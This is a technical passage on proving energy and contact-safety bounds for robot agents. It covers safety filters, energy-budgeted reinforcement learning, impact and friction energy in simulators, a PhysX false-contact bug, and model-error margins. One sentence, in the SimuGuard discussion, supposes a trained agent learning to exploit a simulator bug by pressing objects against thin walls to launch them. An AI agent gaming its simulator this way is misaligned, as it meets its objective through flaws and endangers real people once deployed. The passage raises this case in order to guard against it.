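Califano, Logmans and Roozing tested the filter on a Franka Emika Panda arm with 1,000 updates a second. When they suddenly moved the target by 40 cm, the arm reached 2.3 joules without the filter. With the filter set to a limit of 1 joule, the arm stayed within the limit for γ = 1, 2, 10 and 50 per second, and smaller values of γ kept it further below. In the string experiment, the arm briefly exceeded the limit with γ = 50 but stayed well below it with the smaller values. They attribute the excess to motors that could not follow rapid changes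 in torque.

A smaller γ is not safer in every respect. Suppose a person pushes the arm and supplies up to P_ext watts that the filter does not measure. The kinetic energy can then rise at up to γ(K_max − K) + P_ext, which reaches zero only at

K = K_max + P_ext/γ

An unmeasured push of 10 watts can thus raise the kinetic energy 0.2 joules above the limit with γ = 50, and 10 joules above it with γ = 1. Califano, Logmans and Roozing confirmed this relation by adding a known power, which the filter did not account for, to the motor commands. For six values of γ between 5 and 50, the excess energy grew in proportion to the added power, with a slope of about 1/γ. They also set the energy limit to 0.3 joules and pushed the arm by hand. Giving the filter an estimate of the outside force brought the peak energy close to the limit, but the arm still exceeded it briefly because the estimate was poor.

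The motors must also be strong enough. If a person pushes harder than the motors can brake, no permitted torque satisfies the rule. Zanella, Roozing and Califano state the conditions for their directional version of the filter and for the total limit alike: the guarantee lasts only while the filter can find a solution, and only if the rule holds for the arm's actual dynamics. (Disturbances that nobody modelled come up again in the section on model error.)

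Sampling adds its own excess, which we can calculate for a free mass. Over an interval δ, a constant force F adds Fvδ + F²δ²/2m of kinetic energy. The filter limits only the first part, since it computes the power from the speed at the start of the interval. If γδ is at most 1, the excess over K_max never grows beyond

F²δ/(2γm)

For a 10 N force on a 1 kg mass with γ = 50, the excess can reach 0.001 joules at 1,000 updates a second. At 30 updates a second, γ must be below 30, and with γ = 20 the excess can reach 0.083 joules, about three times the limit for a trapped face. The filter should therefore run in the fast motor loop, even if the agent makes decisions more slowly.

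The next table compares the limits on the mass's energy after one minute, starting from rest. It leaves out sampling errors and assumes that the motors can brake hard enough.

| Limit on the motors | No outside push | Unmeasured push of up to 10 W |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 20 W | 1,200 J | 1,800 J |
| Tank with 1 J | 1 J | 601 J |
| Barrier function with K_max = 1 J and γ = 50 | 1 J | 1.2 J |

The basic tank does badly in the last column because it controls only the energy that the motors supply. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi address this by routing the energy from outside pushes into the tank. The barrier function responds to the arm's speed, whatever caused it, but like any limit on kinetic energy, it doesn't cover stored energy, such as the energy of the tool on the shelf.

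### Training an agent with an energy budget

An agent that learns without energy limits may come to rely on energy that the filter later blocks. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without such limits. The robot arm had to find its way through a maze by touch alone. At each decision, the agent moved the target of a virtual spring by up to 3 cm in each of two directions and chose two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 N/m.

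All agents trained in simulation with a 40 N limit on contact force. Some also had an energy budget, a limit on the power drawn from the tank, or both. A training run ended as soon as the agent broke a limit. Zhang and colleagues kept the protective filter out of training because it would have corrected bad actions before the agent could learn from them. They then tested three trained copies of each agent, with 100 runs per copy, under the same limits as in training.

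| Limits in training, besides force | Average success rate | Limits broken in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | none |
| 8 J | 99.3% | force, 2 times |
| 4 J | 91.3% | energy budget, 26 times |
| 8 J and 0.7 W | 62% | energy budget, 7 times |

The agents with the power limit broke few limits but often failed to finish. Their success rate also varied between copies, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The 26 violations in the third row show that training under a budget does not guarantee that the agent will keep to it.

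Next, Zhang and colleagues applied the same limits of 6 joules and 0.5 W to all the agents. Without a filter, the agent trained without energy limits did worst, consistently drawing too much power, although it had completed every run in the previous test. With a filter that enforced both limits, no agent broke either one, and both this agent and the one trained with 4 joules completed every run. The filter therefore provided the guarantee, but training affected energy use. The agent trained with 4 joules used the least energy, and the one trained without energy limits drained its tank fastest.

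On a real Franka arm, the agents trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine of their runs. The agent trained without them failed one of its three runs when it pressed too hard at a turn. Even if all the agents were equally reliable, a single failure in the twelve runs would have a 25% chance of being in one of those three.

In Zhang and colleagues' equations, the filter freezes the stiffness when the tank is empty, but the agent can still move the spring's target. As we saw, one 3 cm move at 1,000 N/m can store 0.45 joules. The power limit slows the release of this energy but does not cap the total, so a verifier could not treat the 6 joules as a firm limit without further argument.

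### Passivity is not contact safety

By the definition above, a tank with a correct account is passive even without a power limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe the limit as necessary for passivity. The limit matters because it affects how hard the robot can hit or push.

Zanella, Roozing and Califano argue that engineers must not equate passivity with contact safety. Passivity compares the energy a robot gives out with the energy it stored and received, but it doesn't limit how much of that energy reaches a person in a particular contact. A budget of 6 joules was reasonable for a maze, but it is 46 times the limit for a trapped hand. At 0.5 W, the motors could reach that limit in about a quarter of a second.

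Califano, Rashad and colleagues reject the common claim that passivity is necessary for safety. They describe engineers who start with a passive controller, add a safety rule that destroys its passivity, and then add an energy tank to restore it. They question why passivity should be restored if the safety rule already makes the controller safe. One reason is stability in contact with unknown objects, which a limit on kinetic energy does not provide. A verifier that needs both properties has to prove each of them.

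## Accounting for contact, friction and impact

Contact forces also do work, so the energy budget needs a limit on them too. The theorem on the modified energy H̃ doesn't supply one, because it requires a force that varies smoothly with position. When a hard object lands on a table, the force rises from zero within a tiny distance. If the model treats the object and the table as perfectly rigid, the object's velocity changes instantly, which no finite force can produce.

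A simulator can model the contact as a stiff spring and take steps short enough to resolve it. It can instead let the velocity jump, but the verifier then needs a different guarantee, namely that the energy does not rise across the jump.

### Contact as a stiff spring

In the simplest spring model, a surface pushes back with force kx on an object that has sunk to depth x, and exerts no force on an object outside it. The force is continuous, but its slope V″ jumps from 0 to k at the surface. The leading correction to the energy contains V″, so it switches on when the object reaches the surface, usually partway through a step. The energy after the bounce therefore depends on when in the step the object arrives.

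For leapfrog, we can find the largest possible gain exactly. Let xₙ be the depths at which the simulator evaluates the force, with negative values outside the surface, and let τ = h√(k/m). While the spring acts, leapfrog conserves

(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)² + τ²xₙxₙ₊₁

On the step that crosses the surface, the difference xₙ₊₁ − xₙ is hv, where v is the approach speed. One depth is negative and the other positive, so their product lies between −(hv)²/4 and 0. The same holds on the way out with the exit speed, and comparing the two gives

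energy after the bounce ≤ energy before the bounce / (1 − τ²/4)

This is the same factor as for the ordinary spring, whose energy only oscillated within a band. Here the object leaves with the extra energy and can gain more at the next bounce. Suppose τ² = 3, which is below the stability limit of τ = 2, and the last position before contact is exactly on the surface. The object sinks by hv, receives one kick of 3v, and leaves at 2v with four times its original energy. An agent that can time the object's arrival can repeat the gain.

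For a 0.1 kg object and a contact stiffness of 10⁶ N/m, τ reaches 2 at a time step of 0.63 ms. *Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (You, Zheng and Li, 2026) gives the same limit for symplectic Euler, written as h²k/m = 4. Keeping the gain below 1% per bounce requires steps of 0.063 ms, or about 16,000 steps per second.

Robot benchmarks use much longer time steps. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, list 4 ms for RoboTwin and 2 ms for LIBERO and RoboCasa, three collections of simulated tasks for testing robot controllers. With a 2 ms step, our object could approach at 1 m/s, sink 2 mm and leave at 39 m/s, which would raise its energy from 0.05 to 76 joules.

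A softer spring avoids this but distorts the contact. At 2 ms, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m keeps the gain to about 1%, but the object then sinks 1 cm into the surface. The peak impact force falls from 316 N to 10 N, so a verifier that took contact forces from this simulation would underestimate them by a factor of about 30.

The physics engines behind these benchmarks use other methods. As Zhou and colleagues describe, LIBERO and RoboCasa run on MuJoCo, which treats contact as a soft constraint and removes any overlap over several steps. RoboTwin runs on PhysX, which treats contact as a hard constraint and pushes overlapping objects apart within one step.

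### An energy inequality across the impact

If the velocity jumps, we can still work out how much energy the impact adds or removes. An impulse P, which is force added up over time, changes the velocity of a mass m from v⁻ to v⁺, with m(v⁺ − v⁻) = P. The change in kinetic energy is

½m(v⁺)² − ½m(v⁻)² = ½(v⁺ + v⁻)P

So the work of an impulse is the impulse times the average of the velocities before and after. Acary (2015), in *Energy conservation and dissipation properties of time-integration methods for nonsmooth elastodynamics*, extends this to any number of simultaneous contacts. Let U list the speeds at which the gaps between objects open, so that a closing gap has a negative speed, and let P list the impulses. For frictionless contact, the energy balance is

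change in energy = work of outside forces − damping losses + Σ ½(U⁺ + U⁻)ᵀP

where the sum runs over all impacts, and U⁺ᵀP means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results.

Newton's impact law sets U⁺ = −eU⁻ wherever an impulse acts, with e the coefficient of restitution. Each contact then contributes

½(1 − e)U⁻P

This is never positive, because the objects approach (U⁻ ≤ 0), contact can only push (P ≥ 0), and e is at most 1. For example, a 1 kg ball that hits the floor at 2 m/s with e = 0.5 leaves at 1 m/s. The impulse is 3 N·s and its work is ½ × 0.5 × (−2) × 3 = −1.5 joules, which matches the kinetic energy the ball loses.

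The inequality doesn't require smoothness and holds over any length of time, so a verifier can apply it to many impacts as easily as to one. It covers the colliding objects as a whole, so one object can still gain energy from another, as when an arm repeatedly strikes an object.

### When a simulator inherits the inequality

A simulator has to reproduce this balance in finite steps. Acary warns that standard integrators from structural engineering, such as the Newmark and generalized-α schemes, can make the energy blow up when applied directly to contact. The Moreau–Jean scheme avoids this by working with impulses. It computes one total impulse per contact for the whole step, without searching for the exact moment of impact, and applies Newton's law to the velocities at the start and end of the step.

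The scheme has a parameter θ between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight the end of the step receives. It moves the objects with the velocity

v_θ = (1 − θ)v + θv′

where v and v′ are the velocities at the start and end of the step. Without contact, θ = 0 gives Euler's method, θ = ½ the midpoint rule, and θ = 1 implicit Euler. For frictionless contact, Acary shows that the energy changes in one step by the work of outside forces, minus damping losses, plus two further terms:

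(½ − θ) × (a sum of squares)  and  (1 − θ(1 + e)) UᵀP

The sum of squares measures how much the velocities and the spring lengths change during the step. The first term is never positive if θ is at least ½. Since UᵀP is never positive, neither is the second term if θ is at most 1/(1 + e). The scheme therefore never creates energy if

½ ≤ θ ≤ 1/(1 + e)

where e is the largest coefficient of restitution in the model. If nothing rebounds, any θ from ½ to 1 is allowed. With e = 0.5 the upper limit is 2/3, and with e = 1 only θ = ½ remains, so θ = ½ is safe for every e. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the first term can absorb energy that the second creates.

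The balance counts the work of an outside force as force times displacement, so an agent's pushes do not add the spurious energy we found for leapfrog. However, the proof covers only linear systems, with constant masses and linear springs and dampers. A robot arm's effective mass changes with its posture, so a verifier needs a further argument there.

Acary also adapts a variant of the generalized-α scheme to contact. The adapted scheme keeps an "algorithmic energy" from rising by more than the work done by external forces. For the parameters his proof allows, this energy equals the physical energy plus nonnegative terms. It therefore also bounds the physical energy, provided the verifier starts from the initial algorithmic energy, which may be higher than the initial physical energy.

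The Moreau–Jean scheme controls velocities rather than positions, so objects can overlap slightly when a contact closes, by an amount proportional to the step size. An object that approaches at 1 m/s can sink about 4 mm into a surface during a 4 ms step, so a claim about position needs a margin of that size. Some simulators then move the object back out, which adds energy. Lifting a 4 kg object by 4 mm adds 0.16 joules, more than the 0.13 joules a trapped hand may absorb under the ISO values.

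### How friction can create energy

Under Coulomb's law, the friction impulse opposes sliding and is at most μ times the normal impulse, where μ is the friction coefficient. Many simulators combine this with Newton's impact law and use the sliding direction after the impact. But the work done by the friction impulse depends on the average of the sliding velocities before and after the impact. If the impact reverses the sliding and reduces its speed, the friction impulse points in the same direction as the average velocity and adds energy.

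Suppose a uniform rod, 1 m long with a mass of 1 kg, hits a floor at 45°. Just before impact, it is moving left at 1 m/s and down at 1 m/s without rotating, and its lower end is trailing. Let the coefficient of restitution be e = 1 and the coefficient of friction be μ = 0.1. The floor's upward push spins the rod, which swings the lower end to the right. That end is sliding right at 0.06 m/s after the impact, so friction must push left, with an impulse of 0.085 N·s. But the end's average velocity during the impact is 0.47 m/s to the left, in the same direction as the friction. Friction therefore adds 0.47 × 0.085 = 0.04 joules to the rod's initial kinetic energy of 1 joule.

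Acary and Collins-Craft (2025), in *On the Moreau–Jean scheme with the Frémond impact law*, trace this problem back to a puzzle that Kane published in 1984. Shorter steps don't remove it, because the impact law itself creates the energy and a more accurate simulation only follows the law more closely. They repair it with a law due to Frémond, which applies Coulomb's rule to the average of the sliding velocities before and after. The work of friction is then

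−μ × (normal impulse) × (average sliding speed)

which is never positive. If the surfaces stick, the average sliding velocity is zero and friction does no work. The next table shows the result for the rod.

| | Friction opposes the final sliding | Friction opposes the average sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding velocity before | 1 m/s left | 1 m/s left |
| Sliding velocity after | 0.06 m/s right | 0.32 m/s right |
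| Work of friction | +0.040 J | −0.026 J |
| Kinetic energy after | 1.040 J | 0.974 J |

Acary and Collins-Craft build this law into the Moreau–Jean scheme and prove that the resulting scheme never creates energy if θ meets the same condition as before. The result holds for any friction coefficient and any number of interacting contacts, but again only for linear systems.

They compared the two schemes on several examples. In a simulation of a square block rocking from corner to corner, the original scheme created energy at the second, third, sixth and eighth impacts. The repaired scheme never did, and the block followed a visibly different path. In another example, an elastic block slid back and forth without rebound (e = 0). The standard law is known to be safe in continuous time in this case, but the original scheme still created energy at individual contacts. Losses elsewhere outweighed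 these gains, so a check of the total would have missed the problem.

In the last example, a boulder hit a masonry wall. The objects rotated freely in three dimensions, which the proof does not cover, and the contact solver stopped at a loose tolerance. The repaired scheme still occasionally created energy, but about a thousand times less than the original. Acary and Collins-Craft attribute this energy to the step size and the tolerance, and report that it shrinks towards zero with a tighter tolerance. A verifier therefore needs to include solver error in the energy budget even if the scheme has a proof.

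Frémond's law may not suit every material. Acary and Collins-Craft cite impact experiments that support the average velocity, but say that the law is meant for rapid impacts between very stiff bodies. For contacts that don't rebound, the original scheme with θ = 1 also creates no energy. It removes energy from the rest of the motion, however, as implicit Euler did on the spring. (A wrong friction coefficient is an error in the model itself, which the next section covers.)

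### The SimuGuard audit

All these proofs assume that the simulator correctly identifies which objects touch. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX sometimes doesn't. They built SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step of a benchmark and flags objects that leave a contact faster than gravity or the robot could cause. It can replay a recorded run exactly, or with one setting changed.

In one run on RoboTwin, a robot controller called LingBot-VA placed a 10 g can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. Its kinetic energy rose about 12,000-fold, from 0.0002 joules to 2.4 joules, 18 times the energy a trapped hand may absorb. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

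PhysX reported that the can overlapped the basket wall by 27.5 mm, but the two pieces involved were 21 mm apart. Across 99 such events in the same task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm. The can moved less than 1 mm in the step where the overlap appeared, so it could not have entered the wall.

Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a single constant. To find the distance between two convex shapes, PhysX examines triangles built from their corners and discards any triangle that is so thin that it is practically a line. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

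|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test also rejects triangles that are merely small, such as a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm. The small pieces of a thin basket wall often produce such triangles. The search then stops early, and PhysX may measure the contact from the wrong face of a piece. The reported depth is then the gap plus the thickness of the piece, so a wider gap gives a deeper false overlap.

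Version 5.4.0 lowered the constant to 2⁻⁴⁶. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed 20 false contacts with the new value, all of them disappeared, while four real contacts kept their depth. They then changed only this constant in RoboTwin's engine and reran LingBot-VA on five container tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, up from 89, and runs with an ejected object fell from 12 to zero.

A false overlap does harm because the engine removes it by driving the objects apart at high speed. Clearing 21.5 mm in a 4 ms step takes a speed of 5.4 m/s, close to the typical velocity change of 4.4 m/s that Zhou and colleagues measured. The speed can also exceed depth divided by step size. In the run described above, that calculation gives 6.9 m/s, but the can left about three times as fast.

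To study the removal on its own, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at rest in 300 positions in the basket, most with a real overlap of at least 5 mm, and ran each simulation for half a second. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled 4 cm. The last column of the table gives the kinetic energy at the listed exit speed.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Energy |
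|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX with RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 0.38 J |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 2.4 J |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 J |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 0.009 J |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 0.0001 J |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 0.002 J |
| MuJoCo, contacts 2.5 times faster | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 0.02 J |

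The heavier can left a little more slowly but with six times the energy, so a test with light objects can understate the problem for heavy ones. More solver iterations, which usually improve accuracy, made the ejection faster. Only a limit on the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects helped, and even then the can typically left faster than the limit. But when Zhou and colleagues kept the limit at 1 m/s throughout new runs, LingBot-VA's success rate on one of the container tasks fell from 90% to 50%.

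Removing real overlaps can still be unsafe after the false ones are corrected. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and the overlap reached 32 mm. PhysX ejected the light cube at 63 m/s, nearly five times the maximum speed it could have reached in free fall, and the new constant made no difference. The same scene caused no ejection in MuJoCo or in Rigid IPC, a simulator that guarantees that no step ends with objects overlapping.

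No guarantee on free motion would have detected the error that sent the can flying. An ideal integrator would have conserved the can's 0.0002 joules before the contact and its 2.4 joules afterward. All the extra energy appeared in one step, inside the routine that separates objects.

The inequality for the Moreau–Jean scheme would have helped more, since its proof holds whether or not the contact is real. A false contact might stop the can in mid-air, but it could not add energy unless a separate routine pushed the objects apart, so the verifier has to include that routine in the proof.

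Such errors could lead a verifier to reject a harmless agent because a simulated can wrongly flew at someone. They could also hide a real danger, because an object that has flown out of the simulated scene can no longer hit anyone there, even though the real object is still in the basket and could still hit someone. An agent trained in the simulator might also learn to press objects against thin walls to launch them, much as Sims's creatures learned to twitch.

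### Holding the total energy to a target

Another approach is to correct the energy after every step, as You et al. do with a method called A-search. It computes new positions and velocities with implicit Euler, which usually loses energy. It then changes the velocities in proportion to the change in the forces during the step, with a factor α between 0 and 1.1. It chooses α to bring the total energy as close as possible to a target set by the user, which can be constant or fall over time.

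A simulation can have the right total energy but put that energy in the wrong place. You et al. describe an extreme case in which they hung a soft armadillo figure by its back and pushed it downward. With an earlier method by Dinev et al., which blends the results of two integrators to conserve energy, all the motion ended up in one foot. A-search kept the limbs, tail and ears moving smoothly.

A-search can still misplace energy in a stiff collision. You et al. simulated a 10 kg elastic block that hit a wall at 1 m/s and should have left at 0.999 m/s.

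| Time step | Exit speed | Share of the original energy in forward motion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 s | 0.999 m/s | 99.8% |
| 1/300 s | 0.788 m/s | 62% |
| 1/3,000 s | 0.992 m/s | 98% |
| 1/30,000 s | 0.999 m/s | 99.8% |

The result with a time step of 1/300 of a second is worse than with a step ten times longer. You et al. attribute this to a resonance, in which the block vibrates at a frequency set by the time step. A verifier that used this step would underestimate how fast the block rebounds, even if the total energy exactly matched its target.

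Penalty-layer methods surround each object with a thin layer that pushes other objects away before the surfaces meet. You and colleagues use a 1 mm layer in most of their contact scenes. The layer stores energy like a spring, so the objects' own energies add up to the total only after they separate. Even a small amount of stored energy can matter to a light object. If a layer between a 4 kg trolley and a 10 g screw holds 0.02 joules, nearly all of it goes to the screw when they separate, and the screw leaves at 2 m/s. If a scene starts with two objects already inside each other's layers, the layers hold energy that nothing in the simulation did the work to store.

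A proved limit on total energy supports the worst-case speed limit from the section on single objects, because no object can have more than the total. With 10 joules, that limit is 45 m/s for the screw. Any tighter claim about one object needs evidence about how contact distributes the energy. When a simulator adjusts the total energy to match a target, the total is no longer a useful check, because it will look right even if the motion is wrong.

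### Checks for a contact solver

A reviewer can test most of these problems without access to the engine's source code. *Benchmark cases for robust explicit time integrators* offers ready-made cases that are easy to implement, including tests of energy at impact and of angular momentum. *Benchmark cases for robust explicit time integrators* does not replace tests with the objects and settings of the actual world model, which should include the following:

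1. **Step size.** If contacts are springs, compute h√(k/m) for the stiffest contact and the lightest object. Simulate bounces that begin at many different points within a step, and record the largest energy gain.
2. **Conditions of the proof.** If the solver uses impulses, find out which energy inequality applies, for which values of θ and e, and whether the proof covers the robot arm as well as simple objects.
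3. **Work at each contact.** Record ½(U⁺ + U⁻)ᵀP separately for the normal and friction impulses, since losses at one contact can hide gains at another. Positive friction work against a fixed surface is an error. Tighten the solver's tolerance and see whether it shrinks.
4. **Reversed sliding.** Drop a tilted rod at various angles and sideways speeds, and check that its energy never rises.
5. **Overlap.** Place objects at rest inside one another at a range of depths and measure the energy with which they separate. Shallow overlaps are not enough. In the can test, PhysX typically ejected the can at 0.13 m/s from overlaps below 10 mm and at 9.4 m/s from deeper ones.
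6. **False contacts.** Compare reported overlaps with an independent distance calculation, especially for thin walls and small parts. An overlap that grows by 2 cm while the objects move 1 mm is false.
7. **Unequal masses.** Drop heavy objects on light ones, and squeeze light objects between heavy ones.
8. **Starting states.** Check every stored scene for overlaps. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 starting states place objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep.
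9. **Energy of each object.** Compare every object's gain in energy with the work that other objects, gravity and motors did on it. A correct total is not enough.
10. **Version and settings.** Treat the engine's version number and contact settings as part of the world model, and repeat the tests when either changes. The difference between 2⁻²³ and 2⁻⁴⁶ came with a routine update.

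## Accounting for errors in the model itself

The theorems in the earlier sections hold for whatever masses, springs and forces the user enters, so a simulator with the wrong mass can still perfectly conserve the energy it computes from that mass. Good conservation is therefore evidence about the integrator but doesn't show that the model is right.

A September 2026 study of simulator faults by Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gives an idea of how large the error can be. They used Acrobot, the two-link pendulum from the first section. If we count energy from the height of the pivot, Acrobot standing upright at rest has an energy of

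E = 4.9 + 14.7 m₂ joules

where m₂ is the mass of the second link in kilograms. The correct mass is 1 kg. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael raised it by 10 to 300%, and each faulty model had a conserved energy of its own. They then trained agents to swing the correct Acrobot upright, with an extra reward for approaching the upright energy as the faulty model computes it.

| Error in the second link's mass | Upright energy | Average training score |
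|---|---|---|
| None | 19.60 J | −91.3 |
| 10% | 21.07 J | −90.8 |
| 30% | 24.01 J | −88.6 |
| 100% | 34.30 J | −90.8 |
| 300% | 63.70 J | −100.5 |

An agent loses one point for each step before the swing-up, and agents without the extra reward averaged −147.8. Mass errors of up to 100% made almost no difference to learning, so successful training does not show that the mass is right. But the error matters for safety. A fall from upright to hanging releases twice the energy in the table. If the second link weighs 2 kg but the model assumes 1 kg, the model allows for 39 joules when the fall releases 69.

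### Intervals for mass and stiffness

If engineers know a mass or stiffness only to within an interval, the verifier has to prove the claim for every value in the interval. The worst value depends on the claim, so no single cautious choice of mass and stiffness covers every claim. Suppose a weight of 1 kg ± 10% hangs on a spring of 100 N/m ± 20%. If we release it 10 cm from its resting position, its top speed is 0.1√(k/m). This is nominally 1 m/s, but the stiffest spring and the lightest weight give 1.15 m/s. If the weight instead passes through that position at 1 m/s, it travels √(m/k) beyond it. This is nominally 10 cm, but the softest spring and the heaviest weight give 11.7 cm.

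Taking the worst value separately at each stage of a calculation is safe, but it can make the bound looser than necessary. A trolley that weighs between 3.6 and 4.4 kg and rolls at a measured 1 m/s has at most 2.2 joules of kinetic energy. Converting that energy back to a speed using the lightest mass gives an upper limit of 1.11 m/s, even though the trolley can't weigh both 4.4 kg and 3.6 kg. If the verifier uses the same mass throughout each calculation and then takes the worst result over all possible masses, the limit is 1 m/s.

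The interval also limits the step size, because the verifier has to simulate the stiffest version of the model. With leapfrog at τ = 1, the correction factor from the section on stating the bound is 1.33. If the interval includes a spring four times as stiff, τ reaches 2 at the same step size, and no finite correction is enough.

### Uncertain potentials and unmodelled forces

Sometimes the shape of the potential energy is uncertain, for instance because a cable pulls on the arm. Suppose the true potential is within Δ of the model's throughout the region. The system may start with Δ more energy than the model gives it, and the barrier at the edge may be Δ lower. The verifier therefore has to give up 2Δ of its energy margin, however long the horizon is. In the well from the section on position, the mass started with an energy of 0.15 and the rim was at 1/6. The real mass stays in the well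 if the model's potential is wrong by less than 0.0083, or 5% of the height of the rim.

A small error in force can add up to a large error in potential. Suppose the floor under the 4 kg trolley slopes by one degree but is level in the model. Gravity then pushes the trolley with 0.68 N. We calculated earlier that with 2 joules it takes 2.5 seconds to reach a person 2.5 m away. On the slope it arrives after 2.1 seconds with 3.7 joules.

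Other forces, such as a gust of air or a person's push, depend on time or speed and have no potential. The verifier can treat such a force as an extra input of bounded size and add its limit to the agent's in the growth formula for force limits. This allowance grows with the horizon. The allowance for a constant torque can also grow this way if the joint can turn all the way round. One fault in the Acrobot study was an unmodelled torque of 0.05 N·m. A joint that turns freely in the direction of this torque gains 0.31 joules per turn, more than twice what a trapped hand may absorb under the ISO values.

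Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar treatment for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict accurately. The world model defines a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks whether the specification holds for each.

### Missing energy stores

Margins of this kind cover errors in the terms the model includes, but not terms it omits. Suppose the trolley carries a spring-loaded latch with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, compressed by 10 cm, which stores 5 joules. If the model omits the latch, a 10% margin on the trolley's 2 joules adds only 0.2 joules, and the simulated trolley still conserves energy perfectly. Batteries and pressurized cylinders can hold far more energy. A 10 watt-hour battery, about the size of a phone's, stores 36,000 joules.

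Recordings of normal operation will not reveal the latch if it never opens while the sensors are running. The verifier therefore needs an inventory of the energy stores in the real equipment and in the objects it may handle. Each store's full content must be added to the energy budget unless a separate argument shows that it can't discharge within the horizon.

### Finding faults with conserved quantities

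A conservation test becomes informative when the energy formula and the motion come from different sources. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore test a suspect simulator by evaluating the correct energy formula along the motion the simulator produces. If the simulator uses the wrong mass, its own energy stays constant, but the value of the correct formula varies. With a step of 0.005 seconds, a 30% mass error increased this variation about two billion-fold. Even entering gravity as 9.81 instead of 9.8 increased it 12 million-fold.

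To find out which constant is wrong, the method first recovers the energy that the faulty simulator conserves. Acrobot outputs six variables: the sine and cosine of each joint angle, and two angular speeds. The method lists every product of up to three of these variables, allowing repeats within a product, and computes how much each product changes between two moments. It then searches for a weighted sum of the products whose change is always zero.

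Many sums stay constant for reasons that have nothing to do with physics. For example, sin² + cos² equals 1 at any angle, so it stays constant in any simulator, as do some of its multiples. Acrobot has 14 independent sums of this kind. The method removes them by exact algebra, leaving only the energy. It then compares the recovered formula with the specification, changing one physical constant at a time until the two agree.

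Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested the diagnostic on 15 deliberate faults in Acrobot and in Reacher, a two-joint arm. Without measurement noise, it detected all 15 and identified the physical law or geometric rule that each one broke. In all seven cases where a single constant was at fault, it correctly identified which constant was wrong. In seven other cases, no constant could explain the fault, and the diagnostic correctly identified none. One of these was the unmodelled torque, for which an ordinary fit would have returned the best-fitting mass.

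With noise of one part in a thousand, detections fell to 12 and correctly named constants fell to two. Naming constants is therefore practical for simulators but not for most hardware recordings. The diagnostic also needs a trusted specification, because it can show that a simulator departs from its documentation but not that the documentation matches the machine.

The method cannot recover the energy at Acrobot's default time step of 0.2 seconds, because it searches for sums that stay constant and the integrator makes the energy drift. When we loosened the tolerance enough to accept the drifting energy, other sums qualified too, and 62% of the sum that the search returned was unrelated to the energy. At 0.01 seconds, the unrelated part was below one part in a million. Even when the correct formula is known, the drift at 0.2 seconds hides the 30% errors mentioned in the first section, while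 at 0.05 seconds the test detected errors of 0.1% in a link's mass or length.

Shortening the time step also helps distinguish an integration error from an error in the equations. With the correct equations, the Acrobot's energy drift keeps shrinking as the step gets shorter. Gymnasium also includes a variant that omits a term from the equations of motion, and its drift levels off near 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ however short the step.

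### Learned models that conserve energy

A Hamiltonian neural network computes one number, Ĥ, from the positions and momenta, and the slopes of Ĥ determine the motion just as the slopes of H do in mechanics. The exact motion therefore conserves Ĥ, whatever the network has learned. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), an early paper on the design, notes that Ĥ is close to the total energy but not equivalent to it. In a test on recordings of a real pendulum that gradually lost energy, the network predicted motion that roughly conserved energy, because the design cannot represent friction.

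We can work out how much the true energy varies when Ĥ is constant. If e = Ĥ − H is the network's error, then

H(now) − H(start) = e(start) − e(now)

If e stays within Δ of some constant throughout the region, the true energy varies by at most 2Δ, as with an uncertain potential. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) warns that accurate predictions do not guarantee such a Δ. Training fits the slopes of Ĥ to the data, and small slope errors can add up over distance.

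*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026) measured the error directly for a simulated pendulum, whose true energy is known. The largest value of e on a grid of 40,000 states was 0.0002, and the energy drift in long runs levelled off at about the same size. Nobody can measure the error this way for a real machine with an unknown energy function.

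Another error arises when engineers train through an integrator, which means adjusting the learned energy until each simulated step ends at the next recorded state. The recorded motion conserves the true energy H. A symplectic integrator conserves the modified energy of whatever function it runs on. The two can only agree if training finds a different function, H̄, whose modified energy is H. For symplectic Euler on the spring, the modified energy was H − (hω²/2)qp, so the learned function is approximately

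H̄ = H + (hω²/2)qp

With the same integrator and step size, H̄ gives accurate predictions. It is still the wrong function for an energy budget.

Ordinary calibration can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer knows the mass and adjusts a spring's stiffness until a leapfrog simulation matches the recorded period. Leapfrog runs slightly fast, so the fitted spring is too soft. At hω = 1, the fitted stiffness is 8% too low, and so is the model's energy for a given stretch. At hω = 0.1, the error is below 0.1%.

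The remedy is to apply the formula for the modified energy to the learned function. For symplectic Euler with one coordinate, the first correction is

H ≈ H̄ − (h/2)(∂H̄/∂q)(∂H̄/∂p)

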